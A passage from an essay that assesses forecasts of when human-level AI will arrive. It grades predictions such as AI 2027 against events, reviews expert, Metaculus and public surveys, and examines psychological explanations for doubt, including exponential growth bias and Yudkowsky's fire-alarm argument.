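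When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those by researchers who worked specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of that last group's predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. The samples are small, and they can't show whether AGI researchers knew more or whether optimists are more likely to choose AGI work. Published predictions also come mostly from people who think a date is worth giving, so the database probably leaves out many who thought AI too remote to discuss.

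Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists is a more recent failure. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as missed. It gives the same grade to Dario Amodei's prediction about code, Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Of the five forecasts the site had settled by September 2026, only Olympiad gold by 2025 had come true. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often believers are right.

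Hinton later said that his prediction about radiologists had been only about image analysis. Software did become good at that, but radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and carry out procedures. Hinton had a reasonable view of what AI would learn to do but was wrong about what that would mean for radiologists' jobs. A forecaster could make the same mistake about human-level AI by assuming that a system that succeeds at many separate tasks can do whole jobs.

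### How *AI 2027* has done so far

Before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote a similar story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He posted it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and it describes the next five years one at a time. In the story, chatbots become a craze, companies make real money from language models, and AI assistants are in everyday use by 2026. Few people outside the field had used a language model when he wrote it, and the outline turned out to be right.

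Kokotajlo's story placed some developments too late. It had AI matching experts at *Diplomacy*, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but a system from Meta was already beating most human players in 2022. It placed others too early, such as AI propaganda and censorship splitting the internet into rival territories by the middle of the decade. The story mostly describes events without giving probabilities, so nobody can score it the way the Forecasting Research Institute scored its tournament. Many people also write stories about the future, and the ones that come true are easier to remember.

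*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made many more numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared them with events and found that the measured quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of predicted progress takes about eighteen months. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%.

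The overall figure hides large differences:

- **Software repair.** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5%.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Todd notes that in September 2026 the leading company, Anthropic, was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year, against a forecast of $38 billion.
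- **Valuation.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- **Time horizons.** Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' model, but at 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.
- **Help from AI in AI research.** This was behind, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

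The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they averaged them. Grouping predictions by subject gave 58–66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures, which suggests they were not grading in their own favour.

In the scenario, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence takes place during 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same arithmetic at 75% gives about August 2027 to late 2028. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the 65% range moved to mid-2028 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's own median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was the early 2030s, both later than the start of that range.

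These calculations all assume that the rest of the scenario will unfold at the same rate as its beginning. The forecasts tested so far mostly cover a period in which existing trends continued. The scenario's more radical claim is that AI research will then accelerate itself. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR's estimate of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is right, this one quantity is already five months ahead of the scenario. METR's estimate is uncertain, so that calculation is too.

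*Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* reports similar results for another well-known near-term forecast, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. AI has done as well on benchmarks as the essay predicted, but revenue has fallen short of its rough projection. The essay's main claim, that there will be an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029, can't be judged yet.

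#### Why the team's dates keep moving

When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion was 2028. By the end of 2025, he did not expect even an Automated Coder, an earlier step in the scenario, until late 2029. During 2026, the team moved its forecasts earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
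| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

New measurements explain only part of why Kokotajlo shortened his forecast in April. He and his colleagues did cut their estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. But he also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the target to a third saves about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate. More than a third of his revision therefore came from a judgement about the target that METR's data could not settle.

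In August the team added a method that does not use time horizons. It extrapolates the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, on the assumption that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo thought that programmers were twice as fast with AI, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. On those estimates, the excess grows from 1 to 19 in 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

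The starting point is very uncertain. A METR study found factors of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. If the other numbers stay the same, a factor of 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and a factor of 4 moves it to about September 2027.

In November the team revised its forecasts again, and all its forecasters now expected AI research to be automated in 2027. Critics can fairly say that a date that shifts by more than a year within a few months is of little use for planning. But a forecaster who knows which way her next revision will go should make it at once, so good forecasts should move in both directions, as these have. The shifts were also small compared with the stated uncertainty. In August Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by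 June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

### What experts say when asked for a date

People who think human-level AI is decades away usually cite surveys of experts. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 82% of those who voted thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe that vote and their own larger survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

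In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people: participants in conferences on the philosophy of AI and on AGI, members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. They asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The medians of the 170 replies were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. These medians left out anyone who answered "never", as 17% did for the 90% date, so the true median for that date was later than 2075. People from the AGI conferences, who had reason to be hopeful, supplied 72 of the replies. The most-cited authors gave 2050 as their date for a 50% chance.

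A team led by Katja Grace has since run several larger surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, which had 352 respondents. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) and Sarma and colleagues summarise how the answers have changed.

| When experts answered | Milestone | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most jobs, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
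| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| 2026 (LEAP) | Nearly all non-physical work, better than most professionals | 2050, if it happens this century |

The median forecast barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the following year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. The 2023 respondents also gave an earlier date than LEAP's experts, even though they were asked about a harder milestone that included physical tasks. Forecasts apparently depend as much on who answers and how the question is asked as on how hard the milestone is.

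The clearest example of inconsistent forecasts is the 2023 survey, where the median was 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do the first could do the second, yet the answers were 69 years apart. Some respondents may have had slow adoption in mind, although they were told to consider only what was feasible. Perhaps it is also easier to imagine a machine doing any one task than replacing a surgeon. A similar gap appeared in 2016, when experts put full automation of labour 122 years away.

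Sarma and colleagues report that even smaller changes in how a survey frames the same milestone can move the median by ten to fifteen years. AI Impacts adds that researchers must use judgement to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves. A different questionnaire could therefore have changed the dates cited as "what experts think", such as 2047 or 2116, by decades. The surveys are better evidence that experts disagree widely and that their forecasts have moved earlier.

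#### LEAP and Metaculus

LEAP has the advantage of surveying the same people more than once. In 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate how important a technology AI would be by 2040. The ten-point scale places credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

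In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were much more doubtful about AI than the experts were. On LEAP, they are now slightly less doubtful than the experts. They expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030. Their conditional date for AGI is also three years earlier than the experts' date. The tournament and LEAP panels don't have the same members, so this doesn't prove that any individual changed their mind.

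Even the revised forecasts were soon out of date. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured a preview of Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours.

LEAP's AGI question is about what most of the panel will agree, so a panellist who expects her colleagues to be slow to admit that AGI exists should give a later date than the one she believes. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected an earlier report after readers objected to how it had presented a question of this kind.

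Forecasts on Metaculus have changed the most. The median date for the first general AI system was 2055 in January 2022, 2033 in June 2025 and November 2030 in 2026. The estimated wait has shrunk from 33 years to about four in less than five years. In the pattern that Armstrong and Sotala found, the wait stays the same, and the median of a long-tailed forecast drifts later when there is no news. The Metaculus median moved earlier, so the forecasters must have seen what they took for strong evidence. They could still have overreacted, and nobody will know until the question resolves.

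### From benchmarks to general ability

Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who can both expect scores to rise quickly, though Erdil thinks they are much weaker evidence of how close human-level AI is. If he is right, even perfect benchmark forecasts would not make Lifland's dates more credible. In Epoch's review, the groups expecting AGI early and late were equally accurate, which suggests that this kind of disagreement is common, since their dates differed for reasons that a year of benchmark results could not test.

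The persuasion tournament allows a rough estimate of how much the experts' better record should change a forecast. One unresolved question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so someone who trusted the two groups equally in 2022 would have said 5%. The four AI results favour the experts by a factor of between 2.5 and 65. Giving the experts that much more weight raises the chance to about 7% at the lower factor and 9% at the higher one.

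Giving more weight to the forecasters who were less wrong about benchmarks can't raise the probability of AGI by 2030 above 9%, because they also thought it was unlikely. Anyone who now gives a much higher figure needs evidence that neither group of forecasters had in 2022, such as the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, or an argument that both groups misjudged how progress on tests leads to general ability.

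Forecasts about real-world use are more relevant to that question, but there are fewer of them and their results are mixed. Forecasters of every kind underestimated revenue, which suggests that customers find the systems more useful than expected. Hinton was wrong about radiologists, and the effects on employment and GDP have been as small as most people predicted.

How much the benchmark record should change a sceptic's forecast therefore depends on why they expect AGI to arrive late. Someone who thought in 2022 that Olympiad gold was decades away, and put AGI later still for that reason, should now expect AGI considerably sooner. Sceptics who always expected high scores, but doubt that they lead to competence in ordinary jobs, have so far had little reason to change their forecasts.

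## Why the prospect is hard to accept

Forecasters with a wide range of views have underestimated AI's test scores and revenue, and a shared habit of mind may be the reason. Writers on AI have proposed several such habits: people misjudge exponential growth, avoid unpleasant conclusions, wait for others to react first, and stop being impressed by an ability once a machine has it. Experiments and surveys can test these claims without settling when human-level AI will arrive.

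### Growth that outruns intuition

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor in every period, for example by doubling each month. People tend to underestimate how large such a quantity will become, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people the first few values of a fast-rising pollution index and asked them to estimate a much later value by intuition alone. Ninety percent of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it (Teichman and Zamir 2022).

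*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) uses an index to illustrate how people underestimate exponential growth. The index stands at 3 in 1971 and rises to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over the next four years. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so five more years of the same growth take the index to 22,026. Wagenaar and Sagaria had found that most people extrapolate as if the exponent were only about a fifth of its true size. In the simplest version of their model, people therefore expect five years of growth to add only as much as one year would, and predict about 400 for 1980. People who saw a graph instead of numbers used only about a twenty-fifth of the exponent, which gives about 180.

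Timmers and Wagenaar then asked students at Utrecht to extrapolate series that shrank by a constant factor instead of growing. The errors were much smaller, and about a quarter of the students gave accurate answers. Most of the change in a shrinking series happens in the part people have already seen, and the answer can't drop below zero.

Describing growth by its doubling time also helps people estimate it. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked 227 Swiss university students, none of them studying subjects such as mathematics or physics, to estimate how many people would have caught a disease 30 days after it started with 974 cases. Some students read the daily growth rate and others the equivalent doubling time. The study took place in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

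| What the students read | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who answered too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases grow by 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Cases double every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| Cases grow by 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Cases double every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

The last row shows why doubling times are easier. Cases that double every three days double ten times in thirty days, which multiplies them by 1,024, and 974 × 1,024 is 997,376. Few people can work out thirty daily increases of 26% in their heads. Adding 26% of the original 974 every day would give only 8,571, and the median answer of 15,000 is far closer to that than to a million. The example also shows why exponential growth takes people by surprise, since half the total appears in the last three days.

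Most of the students knew about the bias. In both groups, more than 80% thought that most other participants had answered too low, yet most underestimated the faster growth themselves. Levy and Tasoff (2016) found that about a third of a representative US sample showed the bias in full, treating exponential growth as linear. Their laboratory subjects were largely unaware of their own bias and would not pay for help with it.

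During the pandemic, people underestimated growth in coronavirus cases that had already happened, when they had no future slowdown to allow for. This counts against the idea that participants give low answers only because they expect growth to slow down, as it usually does. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), participants guessed the number of cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average.

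The bias is therefore real, but it explains some doubts about AI better than others. It could easily mislead someone who tries a chatbot once a year and expects next year's improvement to match last year's. It is a poor explanation for the doubts of specialists such as Ramez Naam or Ege Erdil, who work with growth rates and dispute what the trends measure or how long they can last. METR already gives its trend as a doubling time, which reduces the error. Charts of AI progress also often use a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps stand for equal multiples, and people extrapolate exponential growth better from such a scale.

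People who avoid the bias still don't know how long the growth will continue, and if they extend every rising curve, their errors will be as large as those of people who extend none. If the imaginary disease kept doubling every three days, there would be 8.2 billion cases by day 69, roughly one for every person alive, and the growth would have to stop. Airliners became much faster until the 1960s, but apart from Concorde and its Soviet rival, they have hardly gained speed since.

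Schonger and Sele found a related error when they asked students how many cases a country would avoid by cutting the daily growth rate from 26% to 9%. The answer is about 985,000, but most students gave far lower figures, lower even than their answers to the other questions implied. People who misjudge AI progress in the same way would underestimate both how soon fast growth would enable AI to do long tasks and how much a moderate slowdown would delay that.

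### Conclusions people would rather avoid

Alan Turing suspected in 1950 that some disbelief in thinking machines came from dislike of the idea. In the paper that introduced the Turing test, he listed objections to such machines. One, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection, was that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they can't. Turing thought this too weak to need refuting and suggested that people who felt that way needed consolation instead. He expected the feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, because they value the power of thinking most and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it.

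Turing offered no evidence for this diagnosis. Meikle and Bonner, in *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), looked for evidence in two experiments with several hundred participants in the United States. University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (2024) describes the work. Participants thought about relations between people and AI decades from now. In one question, they imagined a future twenty years away in which AIs had matched human intelligence, and said how positive they felt about it.

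Meikle and Bonner's first result is that people underestimate what AI will be able to do because of exponential growth bias. Meikle illustrates the bias with a choice between a billion dollars and a penny doubled 64 times. The university's article gives the value of the doubled penny as more than $184 billion, but the correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

The second result bears more directly on Turing's suspicion. People rejected unwelcome implications of rapid technological progress even when they had predicted the rate of progress themselves, so ignorance of the trend can't explain the rejection. Meikle attributes it to motivated reasoning, which means believing something partly because one wants it to be true. He says this is most common when the facts are ambiguous. For example, someone with a 40% lifetime risk of cancer might estimate it at 20% because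 she has always been healthy and doesn't want to be ill.

A participant might think that AI is now a hundredth as capable as a person and that its capability doubles every two years. Seven doublings would multiply that capability by 128, so by her own estimates AI will overtake people within fourteen years. If she also says that AI will still be well behind in twenty years, her beliefs conflict.

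The conflict doesn't show which belief is wrong. People often discover that a premise is bad by seeing what follows from it, such as when they calculate that a disease will soon infect more people than exist. The woman in the example might reasonably decide that her growth rate was a guess, or that it described the speed of computers and not their intelligence. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say what doubling it would mean. Motivated reasoning would be a better explanation if people accepted the same arithmetic when it predicted something pleasant, such as cheap energy or a cure for a disease.

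#### Believing something without feeling it

A person can also accept a conclusion and still not feel that it is true. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith studied the risks of advanced AI for years before ChatGPT appeared. In a 2023 essay, he explained that he had broadly expected such progress, but the danger came to feel more real to him only when he could see the newest systems at work.

Carlsmith thinks people should try to anticipate such changes. If you expect a certain kind of AI to exist, and know you will be much more worried when it does, you have a reason to be more worried now. By the rules of probability, the probability you give something today has to equal the average of the probabilities you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one. Suppose a sceptic gives human-level AI by 2030 a 2% chance, but also thinks there is a one-in-four chance that next year's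 models will impress her so much that she raises it to 50%. That possibility alone contributes 12.5% to the average, so she can't consistently stay at 2%. To do so, she would have to think the chance of reaching 50% was at most one in 25.

This check is useful because it doesn't require her to accept anyone else's evidence. But the argument applies only to changes of mind she would endorse. A fluent voice or a clever demonstration can impress people more than it should, so someone may correctly predict that she will feel alarmed next year and still think the alarm unjustified. Before she revises her forecast today, she has to ask whether next year's model would really be evidence about 2030.

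### Waiting for other people to react

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors who ignored it, only 10% did. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as a student sitting alone, at least one would have done so in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25<sup>3</sup>).

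The groups were few, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, and takes their calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, applied the experiment to AGI in 2017. He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, since most alarms are false, yet people who sit through smoke will leave when the alarm rings. He thinks the alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

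Yudkowsky argues that AGI will have no such alarm before it arrives. He gives several reasons:

- **Experts are often surprised.** In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later he oversaw the first one.
- **The best-informed people set the pace.** A breakthrough depends on what the leading team knows, so an average researcher can honestly see no path to it shortly before it happens.
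- **Research at the frontier always feels hard.** Researchers who judge the distance to AGI by the difficulty of their own work will think it remote at every stage, because they move on to new problems when the old ones become easy.
- **Every sign is open to dispute.** Some experts will always be able to explain an achievement as narrower than it looks.

People who plan to take AGI seriously once its approach is obvious may wait until it is too late. Yudkowsky suspects that much of what they call uncertainty is fear of standing out. He suggests they imagine that everyone on Earth gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and agreed on what to do about it. If they would then find it much easier to act, even though the probability is the same, something other than doubt about the date was holding them back.

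Yudkowsky also tells a story about a conference where most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything and a high score on Winograd schemas, which are ambiguous sentences that call for common sense. Yudkowsky concluded that the panellists' confidence that AGI was far off did not come from any worked-out model of progress. But it can be easier to judge a distant goal than the next step. A doctor may be sure that nobody will live to 200 this century without knowing which treatments will succeed in the next two years.

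#### Does the comparison hold?

The smoke experiment supports Yudkowsky's argument less directly than it seems. When Latané and Darley interviewed the students who had stayed put, many said they thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Some may have been making excuses, but their answers suggest that the calm of the others in the room had changed what they believed as well as what they dared to do. If so, the uncertainty Yudkowsky regards as disguised embarrassment may be sincere, although copying other people is still a bad reason for it.

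One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that people may obey fire alarms because schools drill them to. If so, governments could create a similar alarm for AI by choosing a measurable threshold and rehearsing the response. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is the amount of smoke that sets off a fire alarm. Another reader pointed out that fires are common, so people know what an alarm means, whereas nobody has seen human-level AI arrive.

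A third reader questioned what Yudkowsky infers from failed predictions like Fermi's. Suppose you roll a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the one that succeeds, you should expect to need twenty more, so saying "about twenty" just before the 1 comes up is not a mistake. In the same way, a researcher who thought AGI was decades away shortly before it arrived would not necessarily have reasoned badly. This argument does not justify waiting to prepare, however, because the person rolling the die gets no warning before the 1 and would have to be ready before the first roll.

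Katja Grace, who leads the large surveys of AI researchers, replied in 2021 that most risks have no fire alarm, but people respond to many of them anyway. Concern about climate change, for instance, grew over decades through reports, protests and arguments. AI has partly followed that pattern. In 2023 more than 33,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The heads of leading laboratories now say publicly that AGI is a few years away, and sceptics such as Dan Williams discuss the possibility without embarrassment.

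Yudkowsky expected that saying AGI was only ten years away would remain embarrassing until very shortly before it arrived. It is no longer embarrassing, which could mean either that he overestimated the social pressure or that AGI is now close. His argument fits both readings, so it is weak evidence for either. He was right, though, that experts would keep disagreeing about what each new achievement meant.

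### Achievements that stop counting

People who work on AI have long complained that others stop seeing a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is often quoted as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. If people always react this way, no achievement can persuade them that human-level AI is getting closer, because each one will seem mechanical in hindsight.

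Chess shows why the reaction is sometimes right. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry. But when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, it could only play chess. It searched enormous numbers of positions, using rules that its programmers and chess experts had tuned. The result gave people good reason to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence.

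Yudkowsky, who is not sceptical about AI, explains why the tasks machines master should often turn out to need less intelligence than people thought. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, so the impressive tasks that machines manage first will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Early successes are therefore as much evidence about the tasks as about the machines.

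Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that some test requires general ability. She gives a machine a 5% chance of passing this year if it does, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. If a machine then passes, by Bayes's theorem the chance that the test required general ability falls from 30% to about 7% (0.015 ÷ 0.225). She is right to think less of the test, even though she would have called it a fair one a year earlier.

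The defence weakens as the same system passes more tests that have little in common. After Deep Blue's victory, sceptics only had to argue that people had been wrong about chess. When a language model writes software, answers questions in medicine and law, and proves theorems, they have to argue that people were wrong about each of those separately, unless the tests share a weakness. The tests may well share one, since most involve written questions whose answers someone can check, which is why people who hold the gradual view put so much weight on open-ended work. But a sceptic who gives this reason has to say which result without that weakness would count, and not change the answer later.

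People who expect AGI soon can move the standard in the other direction. Daniel Kokotajlo did so when he lowered the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder, but he published and explained the change, so critics could judge how much it affected his forecast date. A sceptic who drops a test could also publish and explain that change.

### Whether the causes explain the doubt

A woman who doubts that human-level AI will come soon because the idea frightens her may still be right. Rejecting her belief merely because of its origin would commit the genetic fallacy. But the cause of her doubt does affect how much other people should learn from it. If she would have had the same doubt whatever the evidence, her doubt is not evidence about AI. Her arguments still need to be judged separately, because if she claims that AI systems learn poorly on the job, her fear doesn't affect whether that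 is true.

Psychology is therefore most useful for deciding how much to trust an opinion given without reasons, such as a date in a survey, and least useful against Tadepalli or Narayanan, who publish reasoning that anyone can check.

#### Believers' own biases

Each proposed explanation for doubt has a counterpart among people who expect human-level AI soon. For example, executives and investors have a financial motive to announce that it is near, just as a sceptic might have an emotional motive to deny it.

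People have expected the end or renewal of the world in their own lifetimes for thousands of years. Followers of the American preacher William Miller waited for Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and when he did not, some of them worked out new explanations or new dates. Predictions about superintelligence can follow a similar pattern, with a coming moment that brings either paradise or destruction and a small group that has understood it in time. This resemblance may help to explain why some people find the idea gripping. It is weak evidence about whether the idea is true, since nuclear weapons also sounded like an old prophecy and turned out to be real.

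Many believers also know one another, work for the same few companies and read the same websites. The effect seen in the smoke experiment can work in reverse in such a group. If everyone nearby is alarmed, alarm seems reasonable, and each person may mistake the others' fear for independent evidence. Epoch AI's survey hints at this, because its forecasters greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. But whatever distorted their view of the public did not spoil their benchmark forecasts, which were good.

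People also tend to find a story with named companies, dates and plausible steps more likely than a bare forecast because it is easier to imagine, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Yudkowsky applies this to his own account of the last years before AGI, which he calls implausibly specific.

Both sides can thus offer a reason to think the other is deluded, and these reasons roughly cancel out. Better evidence comes from comparing people's predictions with events, or from finding people whose beliefs conflict with one another, as Meikle and Bonner tried to do.

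#### What the public expects

All these explanations depend on most people thinking that human-level AI is remote, and the survey evidence for that is mixed. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies attitudes to AI and animals, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans when they expected advanced AI, as part of its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The median answers were two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Metaculus forecasters at the time expected AGI later, in 2032, and AI researchers typically expected it later still.

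The respondents received no definitions, and some may have thought "artificial general intelligence" meant something like ChatGPT. They also gave the same median for human-level AI and superintelligence, which suggests that many did not distinguish the two. Even so, the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that fear usually makes people give late dates for AI, because many respondents were worried. In the same survey, 49% thought AI was developing too fast, 48% were concerned that it was likely to cause human extinction, and 63% supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans. These are totals for the whole sample, so the most frightened respondents could still have been the ones who expected AI latest.

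Swedish adults gave very different answers. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 of them between June and October 2024 whether AI would ever lead to each of six developments and, if so, when. The table shows the answers of those who gave a date or said the development would not happen.

| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
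| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20.2% | 20.1% | 59.7% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |
| Computers or robots that do all types of job as well as people | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |

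Most Swedes surveyed said that AI able to do every job would never come. Nearly half of the others expected it within ten years. Only 5.4% chose "more than 20 years". Many experts think such AI is far off, but on this evidence ordinary people are more likely to think it will never come.

The wording probably explains part of the gap between the two countries. "All types of job" includes nursing and plumbing, and AI researchers also give much later dates when a survey asks about occupations instead of tasks. Only a quarter of the people Fors Connolly and colleagues invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

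The Swedish answers also allow a rough test of wishful thinking, and they only partly fit it. People who mainly believed what they wanted to believe would expect good outcomes and dismiss bad ones. Expectations of medical breakthroughs fit that pattern, but about as many respondents expected a major rise in unemployment as a major improvement in living standards, and more expected the rise than the improvement within ten years. More respondents also expected uncontrollable superintelligence, presumably the least welcome outcome on the list, than expected machines that can do every job. A simpler explanation is that people expect more of what they have already seen. News reports had described AI that helps to design drugs, but few people in 2024 had seen a robot that could do their job.

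Among respondents who expected a development, education didn't predict the dates they gave either. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly gave slightly later dates for uncontrollable superintelligence, though the correlation was weak. Neither result suggests that better-informed people expect advanced AI sooner, as one might predict if late dates came mostly from ignorance of how fast AI is improving. However, self-rated knowledge of AI is not the same as skill with exponential growth.

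A survey by Fors Connolly and colleagues gives some support to Turing's guess about intellectuals. The researchers grouped respondents by their answers, and more educated people were more likely to belong to the group labelled optimists than to the ambivalent group. Only 11% of the optimists expected uncontrollable superintelligence, compared with 65% of the ambivalent group. Pride in human thinking could explain this result, but so could greater skill at spotting weak arguments, or a comfortable life that makes catastrophe hard to imagine.

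The date someone gives in a survey may also reveal little about what they expect. Yudkowsky compares some statements of belief to those of a sports fan who insists that the home team will win but backs down when asked to bet. The American who answers "five years" may be like that fan. If she chooses a thirty-year mortgage and a career for her daughter exactly as she would have without AI, she has given an early date without accepting what it would mean.

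## How belief in a distant date affects concern

Some people think human-level AI is centuries away and take the distance as a reason not to think about it at all.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In February 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told an interviewer that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. His full remark, given in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, was that in hundreds of years people might have colonised Mars and be dying of pollution there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said evil AI might also be hundreds or thousands of years away.

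Ng thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Translation programs had been trained on more Chinese and English text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated far worse than people. Machine translation has since improved enormously, although the programs still need far more text than a person does. Ng worried more about jobs, because he thought machines might displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers.

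Ng gave the better-known, shorter version of the remark at a conference the following year, according to Fortune (2016): "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains*, he adds that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet". The short version leaves out a premise the argument needs, which is that nobody can do anything useful about dangerous AI, or needs to, until it is close.

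In the interview, Ng relied on the claim that nobody can do useful work on the problem yet, since he did not know how to do any himself. That is a good reason for a researcher to choose another subject, but a weaker reason for everyone to ignore this one. Ng told the conference that he didn't object to other people starting committees to study it, as long as he didn't have to join. He later took a stronger position, calling fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. Hattiangadi and colleagues also rely on a premise of this kind when they conclude from "AGI is not imminent" that climate change is the more urgent danger.

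### Whether a distant problem can wait

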